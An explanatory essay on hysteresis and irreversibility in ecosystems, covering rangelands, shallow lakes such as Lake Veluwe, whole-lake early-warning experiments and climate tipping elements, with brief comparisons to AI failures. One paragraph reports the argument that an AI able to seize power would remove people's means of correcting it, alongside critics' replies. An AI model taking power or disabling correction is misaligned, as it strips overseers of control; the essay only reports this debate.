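# Hysteresis and degrees of irreversibility in ecosystems and in AI failures

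## What it means for damage to be reversible by degrees

Ecologists and climate scientists treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. Some damage ends soon after its cause does, while other damage is permanent, such as the loss of a species hunted to extinction. Between these extremes are forests, fisheries and lakes that take generations to recover, or that recover only after people reduce the cause far below the level at which the harm began. Scientists call this last pattern hysteresis. Failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems may also differ in how reversible they are. Engineers undo some in an afternoon, a few might be impossible to repair, and people disagree about how many fall in between.

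A dry rangeland where cattle graze illustrates the ecological vocabulary. Grazing is the driver, the outside condition that pushes the system. *The interaction of solar radiation modification with Earth system tipping elements* (Futerman, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) also uses "driver" for external variables that start a change, and distinguishes drivers from the self-accelerating processes that complete it. On the rangeland, those processes involve water. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) explains that perennial plants let rain soak into the topsoil, where roots can reach it. Without the plants, the rain runs off or sinks too deep, wind and water carry off the fertile soil, and seedlings die.

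That loop is a feedback, an effect of a system's state that strengthens or weakens that same state. This one strengthens it, because plants keep the ground fit for plants and a lack of plants keeps it unfit. The rangeland can therefore stay either green or bare under the same rainfall and grazing. Ecologists call these conditions alternative stable states.

Two harmful effects can together form a self-strengthening ("positive") feedback. Trees shade out grass, and grass carries the fires that kill young trees, so each gains from its own abundance by suppressing the other. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) sets out the mathematics. Soulé proved in 2003 that, for a broad class of models, two or more distinct equilibria require a positive feedback loop. But many systems with positive feedback have only one stable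 state.

### A ball, two valleys and a folded curve

The state of the rangeland is like a ball on a surface with two valleys, one for grass and one for bare ground, separated by a hill. When a drought or a fire pushes the ball, it rolls back if its valley is wide enough and otherwise goes over the hill into the other valley. Scheffer and colleagues use "resilience" for the size of the valley, or the largest push the system can take without changing state.

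The driver changes the shape of the surface rather than pushing the ball. As the herd grows, the grass valley shrinks, but the ball stays at the bottom and the range looks much the same. At some herd size, the valley disappears and the ball rolls down to bare ground without a push. That level of the driver is the threshold, or tipping point.

A graph with the number of cattle on the horizontal axis and plant cover on the vertical axis shows what happens when the herd shrinks again. One line runs along the top from the left and stops at, say, 80 animals (the numbers are invented). A second line runs along the bottom from the right and stops at 30. A dashed line slants back from the end of the top line to the end of the bottom one, so the figure looks like a Z. The dashed line represents the hilltop, where no ball stays for long. Between 30 and 80 animals, the range can be green or bare, depending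 on its history.

Suppose a rancher who keeps 60 cattle on good grass raises the herd to 81, and the grass collapses. The rancher sells 21 animals to get back to 60, where the grass used to thrive, but the ground stays bare until the herd falls below 30. This is hysteresis, in which a system recovers at a different level of the driver (here, herd size) from the one at which it changed. The gap between the two levels varies, and it can be so wide that the lower threshold falls below zero, in which case the grass doesn't return even if the rancher sells every animal. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a typology of ecosystem change that treats irreversible change as a stronger form of hysteresis with no backward shift.

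The picture also suggests a second kind of repair. With 50 cattle on the range, replanting on a large enough scale might push the ball back over the hill without cutting the herd to 30. Paige and colleagues advise restorers to weaken the feedbacks that hold a system in its damaged state or strengthen the ones that held it in its old state.

### Three responses to a driver that rises and then falls

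A system may follow its driver gradually, both as it declines and as it recovers. Arctic summer sea ice behaves roughly like this. In *Natural system impacts of overshoot pathways*, a review for the British government, Hayman, Huntingford and colleagues (2024) find no tipping point or hysteresis in it, and expect lost summer ice to return within years to decades if the climate cools.

Other systems hardly change until the driver nears a critical level, then change a great deal, and change back at the same level when the driver falls. In the ball picture, there is a single valley throughout, and its floor shifts quickly over a small range of the driver. The rangeland with the Z-shaped curve differs from these systems because it collapses abruptly and returns by another path.

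Someone who has seen only a system's collapse cannot tell whether it would recover along the same path, and the abruptness of the collapse is poor evidence. Paige and colleagues note that a system can tip without having multiple stable states, and Futerman and colleagues add cases in which feedbacks strongly amplify a change without causing runaway change. The type of ecosystem doesn't settle the question either. According to Scheffer and colleagues, shallow lakes can show pronounced hysteresis as nutrients rise and fall, while deeper lakes may respond without it.

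Ecologists also disagree about how often the folded curve describes real places. To demonstrate alternative stable states cleanly, researchers would have to hold every environmental condition constant, start with different populations and watch them settle into different lasting states. To show hysteresis, they would also have to move the driver up and back and find two paths. Hardly anyone can do this at the scale of a forest or a reef, so researchers use indirect evidence. Satellite data from the tropics, for instance, show that places with middling rainfall tend to have either dense forest or open savanna and seldom anything between, as they would if there were two stable states. Critics answer that unnoticed differences between the places could produce the same pattern. Paige and colleagues recount how one ecologist, Sutherland, declared multiple stable points "an undeniable reality"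 in 1974 and then failed to replicate the result. A recorded recovery, or a recorded failure to recover, is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to a collapse.

### Being slow is different from being stuck

Writers often run hysteresis, slow recovery and alternative stable states together. They do overlap, but any one of them can occur alone.

Recovery can be slow without hysteresis. When a storm flattens an old oak wood, the wood needs two centuries to grow back, even though the external drivers haven't changed and the wood has only one stable state.

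An ecosystem can have alternative stable states without hysteresis if both states remain stable at every level the driver actually reaches. If the driver is grazing, for example, changing the size of the herd then never moves the ecosystem from one state to the other. A severe fire still might, and vigorous replanting might move it back within a season or two.

Hysteresis without alternative stable states is the contentious case, because whether it exists depends on how broadly the word is used. Soil moisture lags rainfall by some weeks, so at the same rainfall the soil is drier when the rains are increasing than when they are decreasing. Plotting one against the other produces a loop, even though there is only one stable state and the soil catches up within the season. Hayman and colleagues count such a delay as a form of hysteresis, while Paige and colleagues use the term for systems with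 two stable states.

In principle, holding the driver still and waiting distinguishes the two loops. A loop caused by delay will close, but if the curve is folded, the rancher with 50 cattle and bare ground will wait forever for the grass to return. Delay therefore calls for patience, while a folded curve calls for reducing the driver further or pushing the system directly. People who confuse the two may wait decades for a recovery that isn't coming, or pay for drastic measures when waiting would have been enough.

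### Irreversible on whose timescale?

The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given timescale if recovery through natural processes takes "substantially longer than the time scale of interest". By this definition, the loss of a forest that regrows in sixty years is irreversible for a sawmill with a ten-year lease but reversible for a planner who thinks in centuries.

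The panel's previous assessment compared the time recovery takes with the time the damage took, and named centuries to millennia as the period of interest. Buhr and colleagues print both that definition and the newer one. Under the older comparison, damage to a forest that burns in a week and regrows in sixty years looks irreversible, no matter how far ahead a planner looks. The newer wording drops the comparison and leaves the period open. Both definitions count only natural recovery, so a state that would never recover by itself is irreversible even if a work crew could repair it in a month. This restriction suits ice sheets better than things people build and maintain.

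Hayman and colleagues also give a stricter cut-off, taken from research on tipping elements, the parts of the Earth system that can tip. A change is reversible if the original state can return within a century once the opposite forcing (climate scientists' word for a driver) applies. It is irreversible if either the return takes centuries or more, or it needs an opposite push much larger than the one that did the damage. Under the second condition, hysteresis can make a change irreversible even where recovery is quick. The rancher added 21 cattle and must remove more than 50, so the loss of the grass could count as irreversible even though the range might be green a year after the sale.

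The table below illustrates both definitions. Hayman and colleagues took the judgements in its fourth column from the IPCC, and the thresholds and timescales from Armstrong McKay (2022). The third column gives the time a collapse would take once it had begun and does not include recovery time.

| Part of the climate system | Threshold, °C of warming (range) | Years for the change to play out (range) | IPCC judgement | Century cut-off |
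|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 (4.5–8.7) | 20 (10–100) | Reversible in years to decades | Reversible |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | 50 (15–300) | Reversible over centuries | Potentially irreversible |
| Amazon rainforest (dieback) | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 100 (50–200) | Irreversible for several decades | Irreversible |
| Boreal permafrost (collapse) | 4.0 (3.0–6.0) | 50 (10–300) | Irreversible for centuries | Irreversible (carbon release) |
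| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) | Irreversible for millennia | Irreversible |

How fast a system collapses is a poor guide to how long the damage lasts. Winter sea ice could disappear within about twenty years, and it would return on a similar timescale if the climate cooled. Greenland's ice would take something like ten thousand years to disappear, and it would not come back on any timescale that matters to people. The recovery time is also more informative than the label. The Atlantic circulation, the system of currents that brings warm water north, is called "reversible" over centuries, while permafrost loss is called "irreversible" for centuries, so a farmer in either region would see little difference. The Amazon is an intermediate case. It would be lost for many decades, though perhaps for less than the lifetime of a large tree, and confidence in its threshold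 is low.

Much of the literature leaves these choices unstated. Buhr and colleagues read 996 articles on environmental change in full and found 91 that made substantive use of irreversibility or reversibility. Of those 91, 74.7% gave no definition. Buhr and colleagues distinguish a relative sense, tied to some period or place, from a categorical sense, in which no return is possible, as with extinction. The shift beyond a tipping point is not irreversible by definition, and the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* calls it only "often irreversible".

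### Five questions for placing a failure

Taken apart, the definitions yield five questions that one can put to any failure.

1. Does it mend once the cause stops? The IPCC's clause about natural processes turns on this.
2. How far must someone push the cause back? If the answer is "further than where the trouble started", there is hysteresis.
3. How long does recovery take, counted from the start of repair and measured against a period that somebody has named?
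4. What does it cost? Buhr and colleagues point out that "irreversible" sometimes means only that the people in charge have judged a change too expensive to reverse.
5. Do the means of correction survive? These are the people, tools, access and authority through which anyone would notice the failure and repair it. The nearest thing in an ecosystem is whatever regrowth depends on, such as seeds, grazing fish or the shade of older trees.

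This list is based on the definitions. It is not an established scale, and the answers do not add up to a score. The fifth question goes furthest beyond the ecology, because the definitions cover recovery in general and do not mention repairers.

Lost woodland, as Scheffer and colleagues describe it, shows why one answer does not fit all five. In parts of Botswana and Tanzania, woods regenerated for a few decades from the 1890s, after cattle plague and elephant hunting had reduced the number of animals that eat seedlings. People and elephants are now destroying those woods, and the loss is probably irreversible unless the number of plant-eating animals falls again. Scheffer and colleagues think this unlikely in Botswana because the national parks do not want to lose tourists. In the drier parts of central Chile, seedlings die without the shade of grown trees even where nothing eats them,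 so recovery depends on wet years coinciding with low numbers of grazing animals, and managers cannot control the weather. Cloud forests are worse off because their canopy draws water from passing clouds, and logging ends that supply. The ground may then be too dry for the forest to return.

People disagree about whether AI failures vary in reversibility in the same way. Some writers on AI risk hold that the most important failure would be irreversible. They argue that an AI system able to take power from people would also take away their means of correcting it, so humanity would face a "first critical try", an attempt whose failure rules out any other. Their critics reply that AI failures come in many degrees of severity, that developers will meet and repair milder ones first, and that asking how hard a given failure would be to undo is more useful than asking whether one attempt must succeed.

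## Shallow lakes that do not clear when pollution falls

Phosphorus from sewage and farmland feeds algae, and a shallow lake that receives enough of it turns from clear to murky. Cutting the phosphorus often does not make the lake clear again. In 1980, the Netherlands began a national policy of reducing nutrients in its waters. Phosphorus and algae then fell substantially in most Dutch lakes, but in many of them the water became no clearer.

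### How plants keep water clear and mud keeps it turbid

*Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes two sets of feedbacks, one for each state. In a clear lake, enough light reaches the bottom for plants to grow there. The plants hold the mud in place, so waves stir up less of it, and they take up nutrients that would otherwise feed algae. They also shelter zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that eat algae, from fish. All of this lets more light reach the plants.

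In a turbid lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to establish themselves, so the mud lies bare. Waves stir it up, and so do fish such as bream when they dig for food. Fish eat the zooplankton, which have no plants to hide in, until too few remain to control the algae. The algae and suspended mud then block the light that new plants would need.

The type of algae also affects whether a lake clears. Polluted Dutch lakes often fill with *Planktothrix*, a cyanobacterium that grows in long filaments. It casts more shade than its competitors and tolerates shade better, and water fleas have trouble eating the filaments.

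In theory, only the clear state can last with few nutrients and only the turbid one with many, while either can last in between.

### Lake Veluwe

The best-documented recovery of this kind happened in an artificial lake that Dutch engineers created in 1957 while reclaiming land. It covers about 30 square kilometres and is 1.5 metres deep on average. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) analysed more than thirty years of its records.

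At first the bottom was visible everywhere, even in summer. Stoneworts, large algae that grow on the lake bed and fill the role of plants, covered about 60% of the lake. Sewage works and farmland streams then brought in more and more phosphorus. By 1969 the average summer phosphorus concentration in the water exceeded 0.20 milligrams per litre. The stoneworts disappeared soon afterwards, and *Planktothrix* bloomed all year round.

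In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus entering the lake from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, and began flushing the lake each winter with cleaner water. Phosphorus and algae in the water promptly fell to about a quarter of their peaks, but the water stayed turbid. Algae had blocked most of the light in the early 1970s, but after 1979 other suspended matter blocked at least four times as much light as algae.

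When a lake stays murky after pollution falls, the usual explanation is phosphorus that the sediment stored during the polluted years and later releases. Ibelings and colleagues concluded that this phosphorus mattered little here, partly because of the flushing. Years of pollution had left a layer of loose material on the bottom, and wind and bream kept stirring it up.

The lake recovered in stages. Several severe winters in the mid-1980s probably helped to break the dominance of *Planktothrix*. Stoneworts returned to the shallowest areas around 1990, by which time phosphorus had fallen below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the level at which they had vanished. For several years the water was clear over the stonewort beds and turbid in the deeper parts of the lake.

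Commercial fishers then removed about 30 kilograms of bream per hectare each year from 1993 to 1998, and the stock fell from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Stoneworts spread into deeper water, and zebra mussels, which filter out algae, came back in large numbers. By 1996 the whole lake was clear, 17 years after the main cut in phosphorus. Dredging and record rainfall clouded it in 2002, but it cleared the following year.

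How much of this the fishing caused is uncertain. Ibelings and colleagues think that with 120 kilograms of bream per hectare, the stoneworts would have had difficulty spreading to the deepest areas and the mussels would not have become established. But phosphorus was still falling at the time, to between 0.04 and 0.06 milligrams per litre in the clear years, and nitrogen was low in the two years when the stoneworts spread fastest. Ibelings and colleagues accept that field data alone cannot prove which change caused which.

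The two thresholds are also only approximate. Nobody measured the stoneworts before 1969, so Ibelings and colleagues estimated their earlier extent from counts of the birds that eat them. They estimated the phosphorus level for 1967 from another measure of water quality. By those estimates, the stoneworts had already shrunk to a tenth of the lake when phosphorus was at about 0.17 milligrams per litre. In *Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a general model to the same stonewort record and put the thresholds at 0.23 and 0.07. Both analyses find a wide gap between the thresholds, but the second doesn't independently confirm the first because it uses the same lake's history.

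### An equation with three kinds of lake

Lake Veluwe did eventually clear, but cutting phosphorus cannot clear every lake. *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999) distinguished three classes of lake, which are summarised in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999). Reducing the phosphorus input is enough to clear a reversible lake. A hysteretic lake clears only if people hold the input extremely low for a long time. An irreversible lake stays turbid however far they cut the input, and needs some other treatment.

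One equation produces all three:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water, dx/dt is the rate at which it changes, and a is the input from the surrounding land. The lake loses phosphorus through its outlet and into its sediment, and b is the share it loses per unit of time. The last term is recycling, the phosphorus that comes back out of the sediment. The units are chosen so that the maximum rate of recycling is 1.

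Recycling makes the lake hard to manage. It adds only 0.01 when x is 0.1, but 0.2 when x is 0.5, 0.5 when x is 1, and 0.9 when x is 3. The sediment therefore adds almost nothing to a clean lake but a large amount to a polluted one, on top of what enters from the land.

The lake settles where gains equal losses, at a = bx − x²/(1 + x²). If b is above about 0.65, the steepest slope of the recycling curve, the right-hand side always rises with x, and each input has a single resting level. If b is lower, the right-hand side rises, dips and rises again. The clear state disappears at the input given by the top of the first rise, and the turbid state disappears at the input given by the bottom of the dip. Solving for those two points gives the following values.

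| Loss rate b | Lake collapses when input rises above | Lake recovers when input falls below | Cut needed from the point of collapse | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.65 | No sudden collapse | No separate threshold | Recovers along the same path | Reversible |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% | Hysteretic |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73% | Hysteretic |
| 0.45 | 0.054 | Never | No cut is enough | Irreversible by input reduction alone |

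The lake with b = 0.52 holds about 0.31 units of phosphorus just before it collapses. A slight increase in input then raises that to about 1.44. If the managers then cut the input almost in half, to 0.040, the phosphorus drops only to about 1.25. They have to cut the input below 0.020 before the phosphorus falls to a clear-water level of about 0.04.

Even then they might at first mistake a recovering lake for one that is stuck. With an input of 0.019, just under the threshold, the decline in phosphorus slows to only 0.0006 per unit of time near x = 0.96. With no input, phosphorus would fall more than thirty times as fast at that point.

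The boundary between hysteretic and irreversible lakes is at b = 0.5. Recycling never exceeds half of x, so a lake that loses more than half of x per unit of time will clear once the input stops. If it loses less, the sediment returns phosphorus faster than the lake loses it over some range of x.

A small change in b can move a lake from one of these classes to another. If b falls from 0.60 to 0.45, a lake that needed a 12% cut to recover can no longer recover with any cut, and managers seldom know b precisely. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson warn that calculations of the best phosphorus level for a lake are highly uncertain, even with decades of good data.

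The equation also leaves out the mud that kept Lake Veluwe turbid. It describes phosphorus that stays high because the sediment keeps supplying it, whereas the phosphorus in Lake Veluwe fell quickly. A curve of the same general shape could represent the mud, but the numbers in the table would not apply.

### "Irreversible" depends on the remedy

The lake with b = 0.45 is irreversible only if managers can do nothing but cut the phosphorus input. Flushing the lake with clean water would remove phosphorus faster and so raise b. If flushing raised b to 0.60, the lake would clear at any input below 0.090. That is well above the 0.054 at which it collapsed, so managers might not need to cut the input below its old level.

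Managers can also suppress the recycling, for example by dredging the sediment or adding a chemical that binds phosphorus. Reducing the last term of the equation by a little over a tenth would make this lake hysteretic instead of irreversible. Reducing it by about 31% would remove the hysteresis too.

A third option is to change the lake's state directly, as replanting does for the rangeland. Suppose the input is 0.03 and the lake is in its turbid state at x = 1.73. A single treatment that lowered x below about 0.47 would move the lake to the other side of the hill, and it would then clear by itself.

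Fish removal is the most common push in real lakes. Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022), in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science*, note that removing fish or adding predators often made lakes clearer for a while, but that the long-term results were less positive. At Lake Major in Hungary, managers drained the lake and removed much of the fish stock in 1999–2000. The water was clear and full of plants by 2005–2006, but turbid again by 2007, after the fish had recovered and nutrients had risen. The effect of a push lasts only if the clear state is stable at the current nutrient level. Lake Veluwe may have stayed clear because a large cut in phosphorus came before the fishing.

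### The phosphorus in the soil around Lake Mendota

Phosphorus input is harder to cut in a real lake than in an equation. Nearly 80% of the land that drains into Lake Mendota, beside Madison, Wisconsin, is farmland. UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005) describes a model of the lake by Stephen Carpenter, one of the ecologists behind the three classes. Farmers have spread fertiliser and manure on the surrounding farmland for decades, and much of the phosphorus is still in the soil. The small amount that washes into the lake each year is enough to feed the algae.

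Carpenter estimated that lakes like this, which people had polluted in about sixty years, might need a thousand years to recover. The delay is mostly due to the soil, which would keep supplying the lake with nutrients for centuries even if every farmer stopped using fertiliser tomorrow. A second stable state isn't needed to explain that delay. In the model, though, the lake could also shift to a much worse state after the fertiliser stopped.

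The damage is irreversible by the IPCC's definition on any timescale that concerns the people of Madison. Carpenter, however, called it "not reversible unless there are substantial changes in soil management". He thought that reducing erosion would help most, and also recommended ending imports of phosphorus fertiliser and animal feed. The thousand-year estimate comes from one model of one lake, so its order of magnitude deserves more weight than the exact figure.

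Phosphorus can also accumulate slowly and bring a lake closer to collapse with no apparent change. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson simulated one lake whose polluters bought forecasts of its condition and another managed by an elected board. In both, phosphorus built up in the sediment until a year of heavy runoff set off an outbreak. Changing the price of the forecasts or the voting rules altered how often outbreaks occurred but never prevented them. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson present these deliberately simple models as metaphors rather than predictions.

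### Do real lakes have two stable states?

Everything so far assumes that the feedbacks are strong enough to hold a lake in either state. Ecologists don't agree that they are.

Capon, Lynch and colleagues (2015), in *Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems*, collected 135 papers whose titles mentioned sudden change in fresh waters. Fifty claimed evidence of such a change. Only 27 of those remained after Capon and colleagues set aside short experiments and studies that compared different places instead of following one place over time. Ten of the 27 described possible hysteresis and two described irreversible change. This was a sample in which positive findings should have been common, since the search terms favoured them. (The Lake Veluwe study is not among the fifty.)

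Capon and colleagues found the strongest evidence for alternative states in shallow temperate lakes, but even that was scant. The clear and turbid states usually occurred at different nutrient levels, whereas alternative states should both be possible under the same conditions. They also suggest another reason why plants fail to return. Murky water may kill the plants, and something unrelated, such as artificially steady water levels, may then stop new ones from germinating. This would look like hysteresis, but cutting nutrients further would not bring the plants back.

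Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, had already replied to an earlier version of the same-conditions objection. They argued that only external conditions have to match. Conditions inside the lake may differ because the lake is in a different state, just as bare ground is drier than ground with plants. This distinction is fair, and it answers the objection in some cases where phosphorus in the water differs but the load from the land does not. It does not answer the objection for Lake Veluwe, because the load changed there too.

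Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) posed a more direct challenge in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*. They examined nutrient levels and chlorophyll, a green pigment that indicates the amount of algae, in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If lakes had two stable states, averaging over several years should smooth out the effects of weather and leave two distinct groups, as it did in simulated data with two states. The real lakes formed a single group, and nutrients predicted chlorophyll better as the averaging period grew longer. In the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus alone accounted for 83% of the variation in chlorophyll, compared with 70% when single years were used.

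Davidson and colleagues accept that plants, fish and algae affect one another, but think these effects even out over a few years. They attribute slow recoveries to delays. Fish and plants can lag 10 to 15 years behind a change in nutrients, and seeds and sediment carry traces of past conditions. The researchers add that where managers remove fish without reducing nutrients, the water usually clouds again within 5 to 10 years.

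This is strong evidence about algae, but chlorophyll does not measure plants or mud. In Lake Veluwe, chlorophyll fell promptly with phosphorus after 1979, while the water was still turbid and had no stoneworts. A survey of chlorophyll alone would have missed this. Scheffer and Carpenter also warned that statistical tests for two groups often miss them in small samples. Davidson and colleagues guarded against this with simulations, but in the main one chlorophyll rose three times as steeply with nutrients in one state as in the other, so a subtler difference might go undetected. The overall pattern was much the same when they looked only at intermediate nutrient levels, where theory predicts two states, but only 27 lakes had five-year averages.

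Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) ran the broadest test for thresholds, covering far more than lakes. Their paper, *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*, combined 36 meta-analyses of how natural communities respond to human pressures. In 23 of the 36, the size of the response changed as the pressure increased. Only 3 showed statistical evidence of a threshold, according to the idw press release *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020). The team also simulated data with known thresholds and found that moderate random variation was enough to hide them. Thresholds may therefore be rare, or they may be common but hard to detect. Hillebrand and colleagues argued that in either case they are a poor basis for environmental policy.

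In *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* (2021), Lade and colleagues replied that the results were consistent with many ecosystems having thresholds, and that knowing the risk helps policymakers. In *Reply to: Empirical pressure-response relations* (2021), Hillebrand and colleagues agreed that people can set limits on damage whether or not there is a tipping point. But they feared that, in politics, any limit would become a target while gradual losses went unnoticed.

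In a later paper on why such disputes drag on, Norberg, Hillebrand and colleagues distinguish between showing that a theory holds somewhere and finding out how often it holds. Lake Veluwe is evidence, though incomplete, that the theory holds somewhere. The surveys address how often it holds, and they give no reason to expect a folded curve in a lake nobody has studied. Someone restoring a particular lake needs to know what is keeping it turbid now, because bream, loose mud and old phosphorus each call for a different treatment.

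### A loop without two states

Researchers can control conditions in a jar far better than in a lake. For *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* (2020), Garnier, Hulot and Petchey filled 30 jars with bacteria, two single-celled species that eat bacteria, and a single-celled predator that eats those two species. They warmed every jar from 15 to 25°C over about a month, held it there for a week and cooled it again over another month.

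The jars had five levels of air supply, with six jars at each. In an open jar, fresh oxygen soon replaced what the organisms used, but in a closed one, their breathing lowered the oxygen they depended on, so the feedback between organisms and environment was stronger.

Garnier and colleagues measured hysteresis as the average gap between readings taken at the same temperature during warming and during cooling. For total biomass, the gap tended to be larger where the feedback was stronger, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Oxygen showed a similar tendency, but the jars varied too much to support a conclusion. No jar jumped abruptly from one state to another, and stronger feedback did not increase the number of states.

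The hysteresis here varied in degree, apparently without alternative stable states. Garnier and colleagues call it "apparent" hysteresis and used a simulation to show how it can arise. They used a general version of the lake equation, with feedback too weak to create two stable states. When they changed the driver slowly, the system followed the same path in both directions. When they changed it a hundred times faster, the system lagged and traced a loop, which was wider when the feedback was stronger.

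In some of the experiment's jars, the predators and their prey effectively died out, which changed the readings for reasons unrelated to the theory. Garnier and colleagues also did not test whether the states they saw were stable, so they could not rule out a second stable state.

The result still matters for Lake Veluwe, because its hysteresis loop might also be partly a delayed response. The Dutch authorities wanted a clear lake, so they kept reducing the phosphorus instead of holding it at a level such as 0.15 milligrams per litre for decades. Nobody therefore knows whether the stoneworts would have returned without further reductions, given enough time.

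## Peter Lake and the chance to turn back near a threshold

Lake Veluwe stayed turbid for 17 years after the main cut in phosphorus. People who see a collapse coming might avoid such a long recovery by reducing its cause in time. They seldom know where the threshold lies, but many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach one. Ecologists have tested on whole lakes whether they can detect this slower recovery early enough to act.

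### Why recovery slows

In the ball-and-valley picture, the valley floor flattens as the driver nears the threshold, so the ball takes longer to roll back after a small push. Ecologists call this slower recovery critical slowing down.

Suppose a storm raises the algae in a lake by an amount D above the normal level. If D is small, the excess that remains after t days is

D × exp(−kt)

where k is the return rate, which falls to zero at the threshold. In the lake equation with b = 0.52, for example, k is 0.44 at an input of 0.020, 0.20 at 0.060 and only 0.035 at 0.073, just short of the collapse at 0.074.

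Researchers can estimate k without disturbing the lake themselves, because wind and rain already disturb it. When recovery slows, more of today's excess remains tomorrow, so successive measurements resemble each other more closely (their autocorrelation rises). Each new shock also adds to what remains of the earlier ones, so the swings get larger (the variance rises). The table shows both effects for a lake that receives random shocks of the same typical size every day.

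| Return rate k, per day | Time for half the excess to go | Excess left after 5 days | Correlation between one day and the next | Variance (one day's shocks = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | 8% | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 days | 61% | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 0.02 | 35 days | 90% | 0.98 | 25.5 |

Between the first row and the last, the variance grows sixteenfold although the weather is no rougher.

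### Adding bass to Peter Lake

Peter Lake and Paul Lake, in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan, were two basins of one hourglass-shaped lake until an earthen dike separated them for research. They cover 2.7 and 1.7 hectares (Batt, Eason and Garmestani 2019, *Time scale of resilience loss*). Because the lakes have the same weather, researchers can alter Peter Lake and use Paul Lake for comparison.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, set out to cause a shift in Peter Lake's food web and see whether statistics could give early warning of it. In 2008 the lake held mostly small fish that eat zooplankton, and only about 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. Paul Lake, the comparison lake, had between 200 and 330 adult bass. The researchers added 12 bass to Peter Lake in July 2008 and another 30 in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, producing about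 1,280 young by late August 2009. The small fish gathered in shoals, probably for protection, and then declined, while larger water fleas became more common. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar amounts of small fish, zooplankton and algae.

The team measured chlorophyll daily for three summers. To estimate the return rate, they used the latest 28 days of readings to calculate how strongly each day's reading depended on the previous day's, then subtracted that figure from one. In Peter Lake the estimated return rate was close to zero for most of July 2009 and again in 2010 until late July. Variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. Paul Lake did not show the same pattern, so a regional cause such as the weather is unlikely.

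The warnings came more than a year before the food web finished changing, but the change was already under way, and Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether it could still be reversed. They describe their conditions as ideal, with a slowly changing driver, frequent sampling and an undisturbed neighboring lake. They also don't know which mechanism produced the shift, so the experiment supports using the statistics as warnings but doesn't establish that the lake had two stable states.

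### Stopping the fertiliser

Pace and colleagues studied reversal in an experiment published in *PNAS* in 2017. On 1 June 2015 they began fertilising Peter Lake to cause an algal bloom, adding 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre a day, along with nitrogen. They also fertilised another lake and left Paul Lake unfertilised. They had set warning limits beforehand, and they stopped fertilising Peter Lake on 29 June, after its readings passed those limits.

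Algal growth in Peter Lake soon declined, and conditions there became similar to those in Paul Lake. In the third lake, where fertilising continued, a large bloom formed. According to the University of Virginia, where Pace works, the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

This is stronger evidence that warnings are useful than a study of old records, because the researchers had to act on the readings as they came in. It is weaker evidence about thresholds that trap a lake, because Batt and colleagues liken the bloom to a Hopf bifurcation, in which a steady state gives way to repeated swings. A folded curve would instead leave the lake stuck in a second stable state. So nothing may have kept Peter Lake in a bloom once the fertiliser stopped. The team also stopped fertilising just one lake and continued in one other, so differences between the lakes could account for part of the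 contrast.

Other analyses support the signals themselves. Batt and colleagues examined sensor readings taken every five minutes in 2015 and found that autocorrelation behaved similarly at longer intervals. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that variance and correlation across a lake changed before a bloom. They saw no such change in an unfertilised lake.

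Much of this evidence comes from a few small lakes that researchers monitor unusually closely. They still run experiments on Peter Lake, and the Midwest Climate Adaptation Science Center's *A Case of the Blues* describes how they dyed it blue in 2024 for another test of its resilience to blooms. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* notes that the method requires intense, continuous monitoring of a lake's chemistry, physical properties and living things, which may be impractical elsewhere.

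### Crossing a threshold briefly

If nobody reacts in time, the driver passes the threshold and the valley disappears. The ground where it used to be is almost level, so the ball rolls away slowly at first. If the driver moves back across the threshold soon enough, the valley forms again while the ball is still on its old side of the hill. Crossing a threshold therefore does not immediately commit the system to a new state, and there may be enough time to turn back.

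Mathematicians can work out how long. Close to the end of a folded curve, and with suitable units, systems of many kinds follow the same equation:

dx/dt = r + x²

Here x is the state of the system and r is the amount by which the driver exceeds the threshold, which is negative before the crossing. Suppose that r rises and falls along a parabola, with a peak of R and a total time T above zero. The system returns to its old state if

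R × T² < 4

and tips if the product is greater than 4. If the driver stays above the threshold for 20 units of time, its peak excess must be less than 0.01. If it stays there for only 10 units, the limit is 0.04. Halving the time permits four times the excess. In everyday units, a system that could just survive a peak of 0.1°C above its threshold over 80 years could survive 0.4°C over 40 years.

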